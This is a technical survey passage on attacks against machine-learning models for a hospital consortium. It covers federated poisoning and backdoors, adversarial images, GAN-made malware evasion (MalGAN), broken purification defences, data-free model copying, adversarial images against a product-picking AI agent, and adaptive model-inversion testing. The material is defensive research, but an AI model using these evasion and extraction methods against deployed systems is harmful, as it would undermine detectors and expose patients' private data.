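Zafar and colleagues test what each uploaded model does instead of how its parameters vary. The server needs labelled images for this, and in federated learning it usually has none. An earlier design by Zhao, Chen and others trained a GAN on a separate collection of real data. Zafar and colleagues train a generator against the global model alone:

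$$\min_G \; \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\ell\big(D(G(z|y)),\, y\big)\right]$$

Here $y$ is the requested class, $\ell$ is the usual classification loss and $D$ is the current global model, which stays fixed. Because $D$ never trains against the generator, this is a GAN only in a loose sense.

The server generates a set number of images per class, runs every uploaded model on them and accepts the models that classify them well enough. The threshold for acceptance can be fixed or change each round, for example to that round's median score. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with 10 attackers among 100 participants and unevenly spread data.

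| Check | Label changes: attackers caught | Label changes: honest updates rejected | Backdoor: attackers caught | Backdoor: honest updates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 64% | 5% | 0% | 11% |
| Fixed threshold | 100% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Median threshold | 100% | 40% | 30% | 47% |

The fixed threshold does very well against label changes, though the attack was crude, with attackers changing every label and multiplying their updates by four. With 30 attackers, the fixed threshold kept accuracy at 86 per cent, close to the 88 per cent without an attack, while plain averaging reached only 47 per cent on the same task.

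Multi-Krum's 64 per cent is partly due to its settings. It discarded one update in ten, but about a third of rounds would contain no attacker and others would contain several. The median threshold has a more basic problem. If it accepts only models that score above the median of ten, it rejects about half of them in every round, even when all ten are honest.

Backdoors are the main weakness. With 30 attackers, the backdoor succeeded 96 per cent of the time under the fixed threshold, compared with 98 under plain averaging. This is probably because the generated images don't carry the attacker's mark, so a backdoored model classifies them correctly. Longer clean training helped in a separate test with 10 per cent attackers. After 100 rounds without attackers, the median threshold and a method that sorts the models into two groups by score both held the backdoor's success to about 20 per cent,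 compared with 60 after 5 or 10 clean rounds. The method therefore depends on starting from a trustworthy model, which may not be available if poisoners join in the first round.

Zafar and colleagues did not test GAN-made poison. VagueGAN may well pass a fixed threshold on easy tasks, where it lowers accuracy by only a few points.

### Does the server's generator leak private data?

Like PoisonGAN and the insider reconstruction attack, the server's generator uses a current global model to search for images that the model assigns to a chosen class. Zafar and colleagues call their framework privacy-preserving because it needs no outside data, and note that the images need not represent participants' data. They did not test whether anyone could recognise a person in the images.

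In ordinary federated learning, the generator adds no information about patients, because it learns only from the global model. Any hospital could train the same generator from its own copy of that model. If the global model has a differential privacy guarantee, that guarantee also covers the generated images.

Someone who steals the checking set can still use its images to see what the model has learned about a class, without mounting an attack. Many of the images may look like static because the loss doesn't reward realism, but Hitaj and colleagues found that a generator trained against unaltered global models could produce recognisable digits to some extent. When a class contains only one patient, the hospitals should examine the server's images as carefully as the results of a trial attack, and delete them after each round.

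As with DeGain, giving the server each hospital's model causes a larger loss of privacy. The check also conflicts with class keys, because the server cannot compute the score for a class without that class's key. MCD needs only the parameters, so it can work with class keys.

### Honest hospitals that look like attackers

Position and variety both depend on a hospital's patients as well as its honesty. Suppose the server reduces each model to one number, as before, and calculates each hospital's consistency score by dividing the group's median spread by the hospital's own spread.

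| Hospital | Average position | Spread | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven ordinary hospitals | About 4 | About 1.4 | About 1 |
| Specialist in the rare disease | 9 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Small hospital with very similar scans | 4 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Poisoner using a GAN | 4 | 0.14 | 10 |

A distance filter that discards one hospital removes the specialist hospital and keeps the poisoner, so the global model never learns the rare disease. A consistency check with a threshold of 2 catches the poisoner but also flags the small hospital, while a threshold of 3 flags only the poisoner. If the server uses both the distance filter and the lower threshold, it loses two of its nine honest hospitals.

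Adding a limit on size doesn't solve this. Some federated systems deliberately give more weight to participants whose data the model handles badly. *FUSE* (2026) writes the upload in such a system as

$$u_i = F_i^{\,q}\, \Delta_i ,$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the ordinary update, $F_i$ is the participant's loss and $q$ sets the strength of the adjustment. With $q = 1$, a specialist hospital with a loss of 2.0 sends an update four times as large as that of a hospital with a loss of 0.5 and the same ordinary update. From its size alone, the server cannot tell the specialist's update from one that a poisoner has enlarged.

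Checking behaviour on generated or real test images has a similar weakness. If a hospital has no scans of the rare disease, training may make its copy worse at recognising that disease. A server that checks accuracy separately for each disease could therefore reject most of the honest hospitals. If it checks only overall accuracy, a poisoner who spoils one of 20 equally represented classes lowers that figure by just five percentage points. *FedGuard* (2025) reports that defences based on similarity or trusted data become much less effective when participants' data differ strongly.

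*Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) lists ways a false accusation can harm a participant, including damage to its reputation, lost payments and exclusion from later projects. Some ways of rating detectors give these harms little weight. Sun and colleagues score detectors out of 100, with 60 points for catching attackers and 40 for sparing honest participants. A detector that accuses everyone would therefore score higher than one that accuses nobody, by 60 to 40.

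### Choosing checks for the hospitals

The ten hospitals should start with clipping, which limits how much any one hospital can change the model in a round and doesn't require identifying an attacker. If they have a protected machine in a guarded building, they can also run a consistency check there every few rounds. If the check flags a hospital, someone should call the hospital and look at its recent scans rather than remove it automatically. This is possible among ten institutions that know one another, but not in a network of millions of phones.

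The hospitals probably don't need a generator on the server. Each could contribute a few scans that patients have agreed to share, giving the protected machine a small test set of real images. The machine should test the averaged model for each disease before sending it out. A sudden drop in tumour detection, for example, would be a reason to return to the previous round's model, whoever caused it. Testing the averaged model also avoids judging a hospital by diseases it has never seen. A backdoor would still get through unless some of the test scans carried its mark.

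## Defending a deployed model against generated inputs

Once the hospitals open their paid service, a customer can submit altered scans or use the model's outputs to copy it, without breaking into any system. A defence therefore has to act on the inputs, the outputs or the classifier.

### Two generators that disguise inputs

AdvGAN, an attack by Xiao and colleagues, uses a generator to alter images. The generator's loss falls when the target classifier's output moves towards the label the attacker wants, when the discriminator classifies the altered image as real, and when the change to the image stays below a chosen size. Crowd workers shown pairs of images picked the altered one as more realistic in 49.4 per cent of 500 comparisons, about the rate expected from guessing.

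An attacker who cannot see the classifier's parameters can train a copy on its outputs, then train the generator to fool the copy. Xiao and colleagues' attack fooled one classifier of small photographs only 10.3 per cent of the time when they trained the copy on ordinary photographs alone. The rate rose to 78.5 per cent when they kept sending the generator's latest images to the classifier and updating the copy with the outputs.

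MalGAN similarly generates malware examples meant to fool a detector. *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (Hu and Tan, 2017) represents each program by 160 yes-or-no features that record which system functions it calls. The generator only adds features, because removing a call might break the program. It learns from a substitute detector trained to imitate the real detector's classifications.

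Hu and Tan tried this on six kinds of detector with 180,000 programs, about 30 per cent of them malware. The detectors caught 92 to 96 per cent of the original malware in the test set. They caught at most 0.2 per cent of the disguised versions when the attacking model and the detector were trained on the same programs, and at most 2.1 per cent when they were trained on different ones. The generator altered lists of features, and Hu and Tan do not report running any altered programs, so the figures are better evidence of the classifiers' weakness than of the malware's danger.

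### Retraining on one generator's output

The obvious response is to collect the disguised samples, label them as malware and retrain the detector. Hu and Tan tried this with a random forest, a detector that combines many decision trees. The retrained detector caught 100 per cent of the known generator's samples. They then retrained the generator against the new detector, which caught 0 per cent of the new samples. Retraining the generator took at most one pass through its training data. They repeated the process for ten rounds and got the same result each time.

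The exchange favours the attacker, who can start work as soon as the vendor releases an update. The vendor first has to find and label enough new samples, and the malware spreads in the meantime.

Image classifiers have the same weakness if their training covers only one method of attack. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa tested digit classifiers trained on images from an attack that takes a single gradient step. One classifier labelled 65.1 per cent of images correctly under that attack, but only 7.7 per cent under a stronger attack that optimises each image separately.

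### Training against the worst input

Adversarial training replaces the fixed set of attacks with a search that starts again whenever the classifier changes. The version by Madry and colleagues solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters, $\ell$ for its loss, and $\delta$ for a change that may move each pixel by at most $\epsilon$. For each training image, the developer searches for the change that raises the loss most, then trains the classifier on the changed image. No generator appears in the formula, so the training should help against any attack that stays within the limit, provided the search finds changes that raise the loss nearly as much as possible.

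Madry and colleagues' method gives only partial protection. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked nine recent defences, and this method was one of the few whose claims survived, but it still classified only 47 per cent of altered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Later versions reached 65 to 66 per cent in tests reported by Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) in *TARO*, though against a different attack. These versions classified 87.5 to 88.6 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 94.8 per cent for an ordinary classifier, so the protection lowers accuracy for honest users by six or seven percentage points.

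AdvGAN had success rates of 6 to 29 per cent against several kinds of adversarially trained classifier. The attacker did not know about the defence and had prepared these attacks against the undefended classifiers. In a separate test, Xiao and colleagues attacked a published robust digit classifier directly, reducing its accuracy to 88.9 per cent.

### Detectors that ignore added innocence

For malware there is a defence that retraining the generator cannot undo. Suppose a detector adds 3 points for a function that encrypts files, subtracts 2 for one common in harmless programs, and flags any program with 2 points or more. A malicious program with 3 points can add the harmless call and drop to 1. If the developer forbids negative points, the added call can no longer help. A detector with this property is called monotone:

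$$x \le x' \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \le f(x'),$$

where $x \le x'$ means that $x'$ has every feature of $x$ and perhaps more, and $f$ is the suspicion score. MalGAN's output always keeps the original features, so its score can never fall below the original malware's, however often the attacker retrains.

The drawback is that a monotonic detector cannot count any feature in a program's favour. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018), Incer and colleagues tested one on more than a million programs. It caught 62 per cent of malware, about 13 per cent less than an unrestricted detector, and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless programs. The guarantee against evasion also fails if an attacker can hide a suspicious feature instead of adding innocent ones. The defence has no close equivalent for medical scans, since a brighter pixel may suggest disease in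 one place and its absence in another.

### Defense-GAN

Other defences clean the input and leave the classifier alone. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, trained a GAN on unaltered images and then replaced every incoming image $x$ with the closest one its generator could make:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \lVert G(z) - x \rVert_2^2, \qquad \text{classify } G(z^*) \text{ instead of } x$$

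Suppose an image has two pixels and the generator can only make images in which they are equal. A real image is (4, 4), and the classifier gives the wrong answer whenever the first pixel is above 4.5. An attacker changes the image to (5, 3). The closest image the generator can make is (4, 4), so the defence undoes the attack.

The search for $z^*$ uses gradient descent from several random starts. A digit classifier got 70 per cent of unaltered images right with one start and 99.7 per cent with 20. If the search runs too long, the reconstruction begins to reproduce the attacker's changes as well. Cleaning a small greyscale image took between 0.04 and 0.83 seconds.

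Four models that classify digits kept 91.6 to 98.9 per cent accuracy against the attack that optimises each image separately. Under the same attack, models that tell men from women in photographs of faces were 75 to 82 per cent accurate. Samangouei and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of the defence, and argued that gradients would be very hard to compute through 200 steps of search.

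### How the defence broke

Athalye and colleagues found two ways around the problem. First, they assumed a perfect version of Defense-GAN that always found the closest image the generator could make, and searched $z$ directly for a generated image close to the original that the classifier would get wrong. In the two-pixel example, this attacker sends (5, 5). The generator can make that image exactly, so a perfect search returns it unchanged and the classifier mislabels it.

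On handwritten digits, this attack succeeded every time, with changes only about 1.5 times as large as those needed against an undefended classifier. Defense-GAN would therefore have 0 per cent accuracy against it if its search were exact. In practice it did better only because its imprecise search tends to move the altered images away from the point the attacker chose.

To attack Defense-GAN as actually implemented, researchers ran the defence normally but computed the gradient as if it had returned the image unchanged. This avoided computing gradients through the 200 steps of the defence's search and cut accuracy to 55 per cent. The remaining accuracy is partly due to flaws in that search, so improving the search could weaken the defence. The survey *Generative Models for Security* (2021) adds that examples made by a generator may also defeat Defense-GAN, because they need not contain a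 separate disturbance to remove.

### Purifiers in 2025 and 2026

Most newer purifiers use diffusion models. They add random noise to the image to drown out the attacker's changes, then remove the noise in steps. For a few years, these purifiers looked much stronger than Defense-GAN. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) partly explains why. A diffusion purifier alters even clean images considerably, so attacks that take the shortcut of treating it as if it changed nothing work badly.

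In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) computed the gradients correctly and found errors in the code of earlier tests. Those tests had also purified each finished attack only once, although the noise is random and an attacker can often try again. With both problems fixed, accuracy with the purifiers was below 17.2 per cent. The attack makes the purifier, which is also a neural network, produce an image that the classifier gets wrong. Another attack, which spreads smooth changes over many neighbouring pixels, reduced accuracy to about zero even when the defender purified several copies and took a majority vote.

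Wesego and Rooshenas report that two standard diffusion purifiers scored 0 per cent under that smooth attack, while their own method scored 90.1 per cent. Their method repeatedly adjusts the image using the diffusion model's outputs at several noise levels, and the version in this test also uses a learned model of what attacks look like. The result comes from 64 images in three trials. The version without the learned model scored 88 per cent in an easier test and 71 per cent in a stricter one that followed the gradient through the whole process. Defense-GAN also relied on a loop that attackers found hard to differentiate, so independent attacks on this method would provide stronger evidence than further tests by its designers.

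*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested purifiers placed in front of an AI agent that picks products on web pages. The attacker visibly altered one product photograph on each of 60 pages.

| Defence | Accuracy lost on clean pages | Accuracy, attacker unaware of the defence | Accuracy, attacker who knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
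| Diffusion purifier | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Same purifier with more noise | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |

A longer attack could lower the figures in the last column. Still, the purifier is clearly better than compression, and the extra noise added a lot of protection here while reducing accuracy only slightly. Shrinking the image to the diffusion model's usual size reduced accuracy much more. On photographs containing text, accuracy fell by 35.7 points, compared with 4.0 at full resolution. Lin and colleagues traced most of the loss to the few details that decide the answer, such as the strokes of a word. On a chest scan, that detail may be a small shadow.

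### Copying a model without any data

The attacks on unseen classifiers described above train their copies partly on real images or programs. DFME, the data-free model extraction by Truong and colleagues, does without them. With $V$ for the original model and $S$ for the copy, the contest between its generator and the copy is

$$\min_S \max_G \; \mathbb{E}_z\big[\lVert V(G(z)) - S(G(z)) \rVert_1\big].$$

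If the deployed model gives a generated image a score of 0.9 for pneumonia and the attacker's copy gives it 0.5, the image is a useful query for the attacker because it shows where the copy is wrong.

To improve, the generator needs to know how the original's answer would change with each pixel, and the attacker cannot see the original's parameters. A small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so testing them one at a time would take 3,073 queries per image. The attacker instead moves all the pixels a tiny distance $\epsilon$ in one random direction $u$, asks again, and estimates the gradient of the disagreement $L$ as

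$$\hat{g} = d\,\frac{L(x+\epsilon u) - L(x)}{\epsilon}\,u,$$

where $d$ is the number of values in the image and $u$ has length 1. One estimate is very rough, but the errors tend to cancel over many images. This is why the attack needed between 2 million and 20 million queries.

*MAZE*, by Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020), follows the same plan. With budgets of 5 to 30 million queries, its copies reached 90% to 99% of the originals' accuracy. Using a few real examples of the private data cut the number of queries needed by a factor of 2 to 24.

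### Limits that apply to every customer

A cap on queries is most effective against data-free copying. A limit of 200 scans a day would not affect an honest clinic that sends fewer, but an attacker with one account would need 27 years to make 2 million queries and 274 years to make 20 million. Even if the attacker cut the larger number 24-fold, the queries would take more than 11 years. However, an attacker with 100 accounts could make 20 million queries in under three years, so the cap only works if the seller knows who its customers are.

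Rounding the scores interferes with the gradient estimate. If a tiny step moves the score for pneumonia from 0.93012 to 0.93015, a service that rounds to two decimals returns 0.93 both times, and the estimated gradient is zero. The attacker can take larger steps, or compute the generator's gradient through the copy instead of the original. MalGAN used the second method against a detector that returned only a verdict. Rounding therefore makes copying harder but does not prevent it. Two decimals are enough for most clinical purposes, whereas returning only the name of the disease would omit the model's confidence.

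Neither limit does much to stop someone who already has suitable images. At 200 a day, a customer could submit 50,000 public chest scans in 250 days. The copy that Truong and colleagues trained on closely related photographs came within two points of the original.

### Defences aimed at synthetic queries

Generated queries often look unlike anything an honest customer would send, and defenders have tried to exploit this in three ways.

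PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues proposed in 2018, measures how far each new query lies from the customer's earlier ones in the same class. For honest customers these distances tend to follow a bell curve, and PRADA raises an alarm when they no longer do. It caught every copying attack known at the time without a false alarm, but those attacks predate DFME and MAZE. An attacker could also evade detection by spreading the queries over several accounts or mixing in ordinary images.

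Adaptive Misinformation, by Kariyappa and Qureshi (2020), gives misleading answers. The service blends the true scores $f(x)$ with those of a second model $\hat{f}$ trained to be wrong:

$$y' = (1-\alpha)\, f(x) + \alpha\, \hat{f}(x)$$

The weight $\alpha$ is close to 0 for familiar inputs and rises towards 1 for unfamiliar ones. The defence lowered the accuracy of copies by up to 40 per cent and the accuracy for honest users by less than 0.5 per cent. But the honest users in that test sent only the kinds of image the model was trained on.

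In MeCo, a defence from 2023, the developer adds random variation to the inputs and trains the classifier to stay accurate on real images despite it. The classifier's answers to generated images become erratic, which disrupts both the copy's training and the gradient estimate. Its designers report that it greatly weakens data-free attacks, including those that use only the predicted label. An attacker might average out some of the randomness by repeating each query, but this would require more queries.

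| Measure | Effect on a copier | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| **Cap of 200 a day** | 20 million queries take 274 years per account | None for small clinics |
| **Rounded scores** | Spoils estimates from tiny steps | Slight loss of detail |
| **PRADA** | Can expose unusual query patterns | Possible false alarms |
| **Adaptive Misinformation** | Lowers the copy's accuracy by up to 40 per cent | Under 0.5 per cent accuracy; wrong answers on unfamiliar inputs |
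| **MeCo** | Makes answers to generated images unreliable | Depends on the random variation |

### The hospitals' paid service

The hospitals should start with the cap and the rounding, and sell only to clinics they have identified. These measures make it impractical to copy the model with a generator, so an attacker would more likely use public scans. A defence that looks for synthetic images would probably miss those scans, so adding one would help little. It would help more to forbid copying in the contract and to phone any clinic whose volume suddenly jumps.

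Services that diagnose medical scans should not use misleading answers as a defence against unfamiliar inputs, because a real patient's scan is also unfamiliar if it shows a disease outside the model's list. For any unfamiliar scan, the service should decline to give a diagnosis and refer the clinic to a radiologist.

Evasion is harder to prevent, because a single doctored scan is enough to support a false insurance claim. The query cap slows an outsider who must query the classifier to learn about it, but a dishonest employee with a copy needs no queries. Adversarial training is the most dependable defence here. The hospitals should measure how much accuracy it loses on each disease, since the six or seven points lost on photographs could fall mostly on the rare ones. A diffusion purifier is a poor choice for now because it may smooth away the finding that matters, and *Keep It Real* (2025)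 lists heavy computation as a major drawback of such defences.

Insurers should also have a radiologist read the scan before they pay a large claim. AdvGAN's changes are small enough that the radiologist should still reach the right diagnosis from a doctored scan.

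## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows about it

Designers usually test a defence against attacks that already exist. A real attacker can read the paper that describes the defence and adjust the attack to it, which is how Athalye and colleagues broke Defense-GAN. An adaptive test makes the same adjustment before anyone relies on the defence. For a trained classifier like the hospitals', it has six steps:

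1. Reproduce the published attack on an undefended model.
2. Add the defence and run the same attack again.
3. Adapt the attack to the defence.
4. Change the generator.
5. Change the judge that decides whether a reconstruction succeeded.
6. Measure what the defence costs honest users.

In 2026, Smith, Torp and Breuer carried out most of these steps for model inversion in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*. They attacked face classifiers trained in 13 ways: with eight published defences, Mixup, two strengths of adversarial training, a method that deliberately makes a model fragile, and no defence. They used two photograph collections, FaceScrub and CelebA, and two network designs, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169, for a total of 52 models.

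### Getting a baseline

If PPA recovers nothing from an undefended classifier, the attack may have a bug or use poorly chosen public images, so a low score with the defence in place would not show that the defence works. Smith and colleagues measured an attack accuracy of 82.3 per cent on an undefended ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub, which shows that their attack worked.

Three groups tested the same defences with standard PPA on FaceScrub and ResNet-152 and got quite different results, so published figures can't replace running the attack.

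| Defence | Peng, Han and colleagues | Zhang, Lan and colleagues | Smith and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDO | 35.1% | 49.4% | 75.4% |
| TL-DMI | 25.1% | 25.9% | 15.1% |
| Negative smoothing | 8.4% | 16.0% | 10.5% |

The accuracy of attacks against BiDO more than doubles from the first column to the last. The defence's settings probably explain this, since Ho and colleagues found BiDO sensitive to small changes in its two weights. Model accuracy doesn't explain it, because the BiDO models in the last two columns had nearly the same test accuracy, 92.5 and 92.0 per cent. A hospital that used the 35 per cent figure in a risk assessment could be badly wrong about its own model.

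### Adapting the attack

To adapt an attack, the tester finds the part that the defence interferes with and replaces that part. Negative smoothing and Trap-MID both interfere with the search, so the tester should try a different search method.

Smith and colleagues made two simple changes to PPA, giving it a different loss and larger steps. They kept the generator and the model under attack the same. They tried two alternative losses on every model, so they did not tailor the attack closely to each defence. The table gives their results for FaceScrub with ResNet-152. The last column compares each model's leakage with the undefended model's, using the strongest attack on each.

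| Training | Test accuracy | Standard attack | Strongest attack | Leakage removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% | |
| TL-DMI | 89.1% | 15.1% | 45.9% | 53% |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 59.0% | 39% |
| Negative smoothing | 91.1% | 10.5% | 69.2% | 29% |
| MIDRE | 94.1% | 45.6% | 70.4% | 27% |
| Trap-MID | 92.6% | 40.1% | 87.3% | 10% |
| BiDO | 92.0% | 75.4% | 87.6% | 10% |
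| Mixup | 97.1% | 48.8% | 90.6% | 7% |

Negative smoothing appeared to remove 87 per cent of the leakage under the standard attack, but only 29 per cent under the strongest. Under the strongest attack, Trap-MID leaked more than the undefended model had under the standard one. It still helped a little compared with the undefended model under the same attack, which leaked 96.9 per cent.

Under the strongest attack, the score for negative smoothing rose more than sixfold, and 25 of the 26 ResNet-152 models leaked more. A small rise would be weak evidence, because the strongest attack is the best of three and so no score could fall. The pattern was similar on DenseNet-169, where the score for TL-DMI rose from 29.4 to 67.4 per cent. The 2025 survey *Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses* had called TL-DMI "invulnerable to MI attacks".

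On CelebA, the two changes raised the attack's score against ResNet-152 with negative smoothing only from 34.0 to 35.9 per cent, while the score against the undefended model rose from 45.9 to 69.5 per cent. The defence may be stronger on that data, or these may be the wrong changes for that model. The scores can't show which explanation is right, because even an adapted attack gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could recover.

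Struppek and colleagues came close to finding the weakness in negative smoothing when they introduced it. They tried changing the attack's loss and using larger steps, but according to Smith and colleagues, they did not try the combination of two changes that worked. A tester should therefore try adaptations in combination as well as singly.

Testing with more than one attack also helps. IF-GMI adjusts values inside the generator as well as its noise input. The same two changes helped it little except against negative smoothing, where they raised its accuracy from 8.7 to 53.2 per cent. But without adaptation, IF-GMI scored 63.3 per cent against Trap-MID, compared with 40.1 per cent for standard PPA.

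The Mixup result matters most to the hospitals, because Mixup was their first choice. Zhang, Lan and colleagues measured an attack accuracy of 10.93 per cent against it on the same photographs and type of network, whereas Smith and colleagues measured 48.8 per cent before adapting the attack. The two groups trained their Mixup models differently, so the results are not directly comparable. The adapted attack might not reach 90.6 per cent against the better-protected model, but the hospitals can't count on that. They should compare Mixup and TL-DMI against the adapted attack, at the settings they intend to use.

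### Replacing the GAN with a diffusion model

Most of these defences date from when GANs were the usual generators for inversion. An attacker can now download a diffusion model instead, and a defence that exploits a weakness of GANs may not work against it. The clearest failure so far is in poisoning, where the consistency check that caught VagueGAN by its lack of variety missed the poison that the same research group made with a diffusion model.

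There is little direct evidence on inversion of classifiers. In *Model Inversion Attacks Through Target-Specific Conditional Diffusion Models*, Li, Hao and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model on public faces sorted using the target classifier, then fine-tuned it with the classifier's help. BiDO lowered the attack's accuracy only from 93.5 to 81.0 per cent. The diffusion model may not be the reason, because in Liu and Chen's tests BiDO also left the accuracy of PLG-MI, a GAN attack, near 90 per cent.

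Li and colleagues also attacked an undefended classifier of chest X-rays with 14 disease labels. Using public scans from a different collection, the diffusion attack scored 70.4 per cent, compared with 50.5 per cent for the best of three GAN attacks. On faces, the best GAN attack had scored slightly higher than the diffusion attack. The scans were only 64 pixels across and each class covered many patients, so the result is weak evidence about whether an attack could recover one patient's anatomy. It is still a good reason for the hospitals not to test with a GAN alone.

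Most work from 2025 and 2026 concerns related systems. *DiffMI* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a single ready-made diffusion model to reconstruct faces from the embeddings that face recognition systems store. Two of its four targets, DCTDP and PartialFace, were designed to resist such reconstruction. On LFW, a standard collection of face photographs, the reconstructions matched other photographs of the same person 92.9 per cent of the time for DCTDP and 84.4 per cent for PartialFace. The rate was lower, at 74.5 per cent, for FaceNet, an older system with no such protection.

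The special designs therefore gave no visible advantage. But a comparable GAN attack had already reached 83.1 per cent against DCTDP, so the diffusion model made an existing problem worse. *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) also reports that a pretrained diffusion model can rebuild faces from partial and protected embeddings, and that the rebuilt faces can be used to get into other face recognition systems.

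*DRAG* (Lei, Chen and Chen, 2025) attacks split inference, the equivalent of split learning for a model already in use. The attacker sees the intermediate result that a user's device sends to the server and tries to reconstruct the image that produced it. The attack steers Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, towards an image that would give the same intermediate result. It could still reconstruct inputs from networks protected by DISCO and NoPeek, which had stood out among the defences in an earlier study of a GAN-based attack. The test used 30 images, which is enough to show that the defences can fail but gives only a rough idea of how often.

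None of these studies tests a diffusion model against Mixup, TL-DMI, negative smoothing or Trap-MID, so the hospitals would have to run this step themselves for those defences. It need not take much computing time, since retraining the generator in *DiffMI* on 28,000 faces took about 16 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

### Changing the judge

The classifier used to evaluate the reconstructions was trained on photographs of the same people as the target was, and it can count too many or too few reconstructions as successful.

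Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, found that the standard evaluation model counts far too many failed reconstructions as successes. They ran PPA against a FaceScrub classifier and collected the reconstructions that did not look like the intended person. The evaluation model still assigned 89 per cent of these to that person. When they gave it ordinary photographs of strangers, each paired with a random name from the collection, it matched the photograph to the name less than 1 per cent of the time.

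An attack searches for images that one classifier labels "Alice". A second classifier trained for the same task tends to make the same mistakes, so using it to judge the attack can greatly inflate the reported accuracy. Suppose 100 reconstructions include 40 good likenesses and 60 failures. A judge that accepts every likeness and 89 per cent of the failures would give an attack accuracy of 93 per cent. Ho and colleagues propose using a multimodal language model as the judge, since it was not trained to classify these particular people. They re-examined 27 attack set-ups this way and found high rates of false success throughout.

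Smith and colleagues also found errors in the other direction. They scored the same saved images with a second, adversarially trained judge, which should rely more on visible features because of that training. These scores are for the standard attack on FaceScrub and ResNet-152.

| Model under attack | Standard judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3% | 46.3% |
| Mixup | 48.8% | 33.1% |
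| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 23.2% |
| Negative smoothing | 10.5% | 6.9% |
| Adversarial training, weaker | 67.6% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial training, stronger | 43.0% | 90.1% |

Strong adversarial training halves the leakage as measured by the first judge but nearly doubles it as measured by the second. The judges recognise real photographs with 96.9 and 93.3 per cent accuracy respectively, and Smith and colleagues treat neither as the truth. The second judge was trained by the same method as the two models it scores highest, so it may share their mistakes in the way Ho and colleagues describe. A third measure, the distance in FaceNet's embedding between each reconstruction and the nearest real photograph, is nearly the same for the strongly trained model (0.849) and the undefended one (0.806).

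The effect of adapting the attack does not depend on which judge is used. Measured with the second judge, the strongest attack raised leakage from 6.9 to 47.6 per cent for negative smoothing, from 23.2 to 65.5 per cent for Trap-MID and from 33.1 to 71.9 per cent for Mixup.

When automated judges disagree about a reconstruction, people can decide. In *DiffMI*, ten participants matched a reconstruction to one of three candidates. They chose correctly about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The hospitals could ask radiologists to match a reconstructed scan to one of three patients who all have the same disease. If the reconstruction shows only what the disease looks like, the radiologists should do no better than guessing.

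### The link between leakage and robustness

Running every attack with every generator and judge takes a lot of work, so a property that predicted leakage would be useful. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) proposed adversarial robustness, a model's accuracy on images that an attacker has slightly altered, as that property.

A classifier can recognise Alice by the shape of her jaw, which survives small changes to the pixels, or by invisible patterns that predict her name but disappear after a tiny change. Torp and colleagues call the first kind of feature robust and the second non-robust. An inversion attack can exploit robust features well because a generator can produce faces with different jaws. A model that relies on non-robust features gives the attacker little that would look like Alice.

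Two experiments tested the usual explanation for leakage, which is that the model keeps too much information about its training images. The first gave the training photographs random labels, so that the network could only memorise them. It learned 99.6 per cent of the labels, yet PPA recovered nothing useful. This is less surprising than it sounds, since a class of random people has no typical face to recover. The second experiment, which is more persuasive, deleted 97.8 per cent of the pixels in every photograph before training. The attack still scored 59.2 per cent, compared with 63.4 per cent against an undefended model with similar test accuracy trained on whole photographs.

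They then fitted a formula to 18 models, which were either undefended or protected by MID, BiDO or TL-DMI:

$$\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A + \beta_2 A_{0.0025} + \beta_3 A_{0.0005} + \beta_4 A_{0.00001}$$

Here $\mu$ is the predicted attack accuracy, $A$ is ordinary test accuracy, and each of the other terms is accuracy when an attacker may change every pixel by that fraction of the full brightness range. The fit was very close, with a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 would be perfect. Each percentage point less leakage was associated with a loss of 0.31 points of accuracy at the largest of the three pixel changes. At the middle one, the estimated loss was 5.4 points, but the plausible range of 2.9 to 58.3 is too wide to make that estimate reliable for planning.

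Torp and colleagues said that the link did not hold for defences that mainly obstruct the search, such as negative smoothing and Trap-MID. Smith and colleagues suspected that weak attacks were hiding the link. They fitted the formula to 16 models trained in the original four ways, then used it to predict leakage in 32 others. With the standard attack and judge, the pseudo-$R^2$ on those 32 was 0.60 and the typical error was 28 percentage points. With the strongest attack and the second judge, the pseudo-$R^2$ rose to 0.74 and the typical error fell to 16 points. Peng, Han and colleagues had proposed a measure of how well a model's gradients match the changes a generator can make. It predicted leakage much less well, with a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.085 on the same 32 models.

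An error of 16 points is too large to rely on when approving a particular defence. In the FaceScrub tests on ResNet-152, the Trap-MID and TL-DMI models both had zero accuracy at the two larger pixel changes and about 85 per cent at the smallest, so their robustness was practically the same. But the strongest attack scored 87.3 per cent against one and 45.9 per cent against the other. The evidence is also limited to high-resolution image classifiers, mostly of faces.

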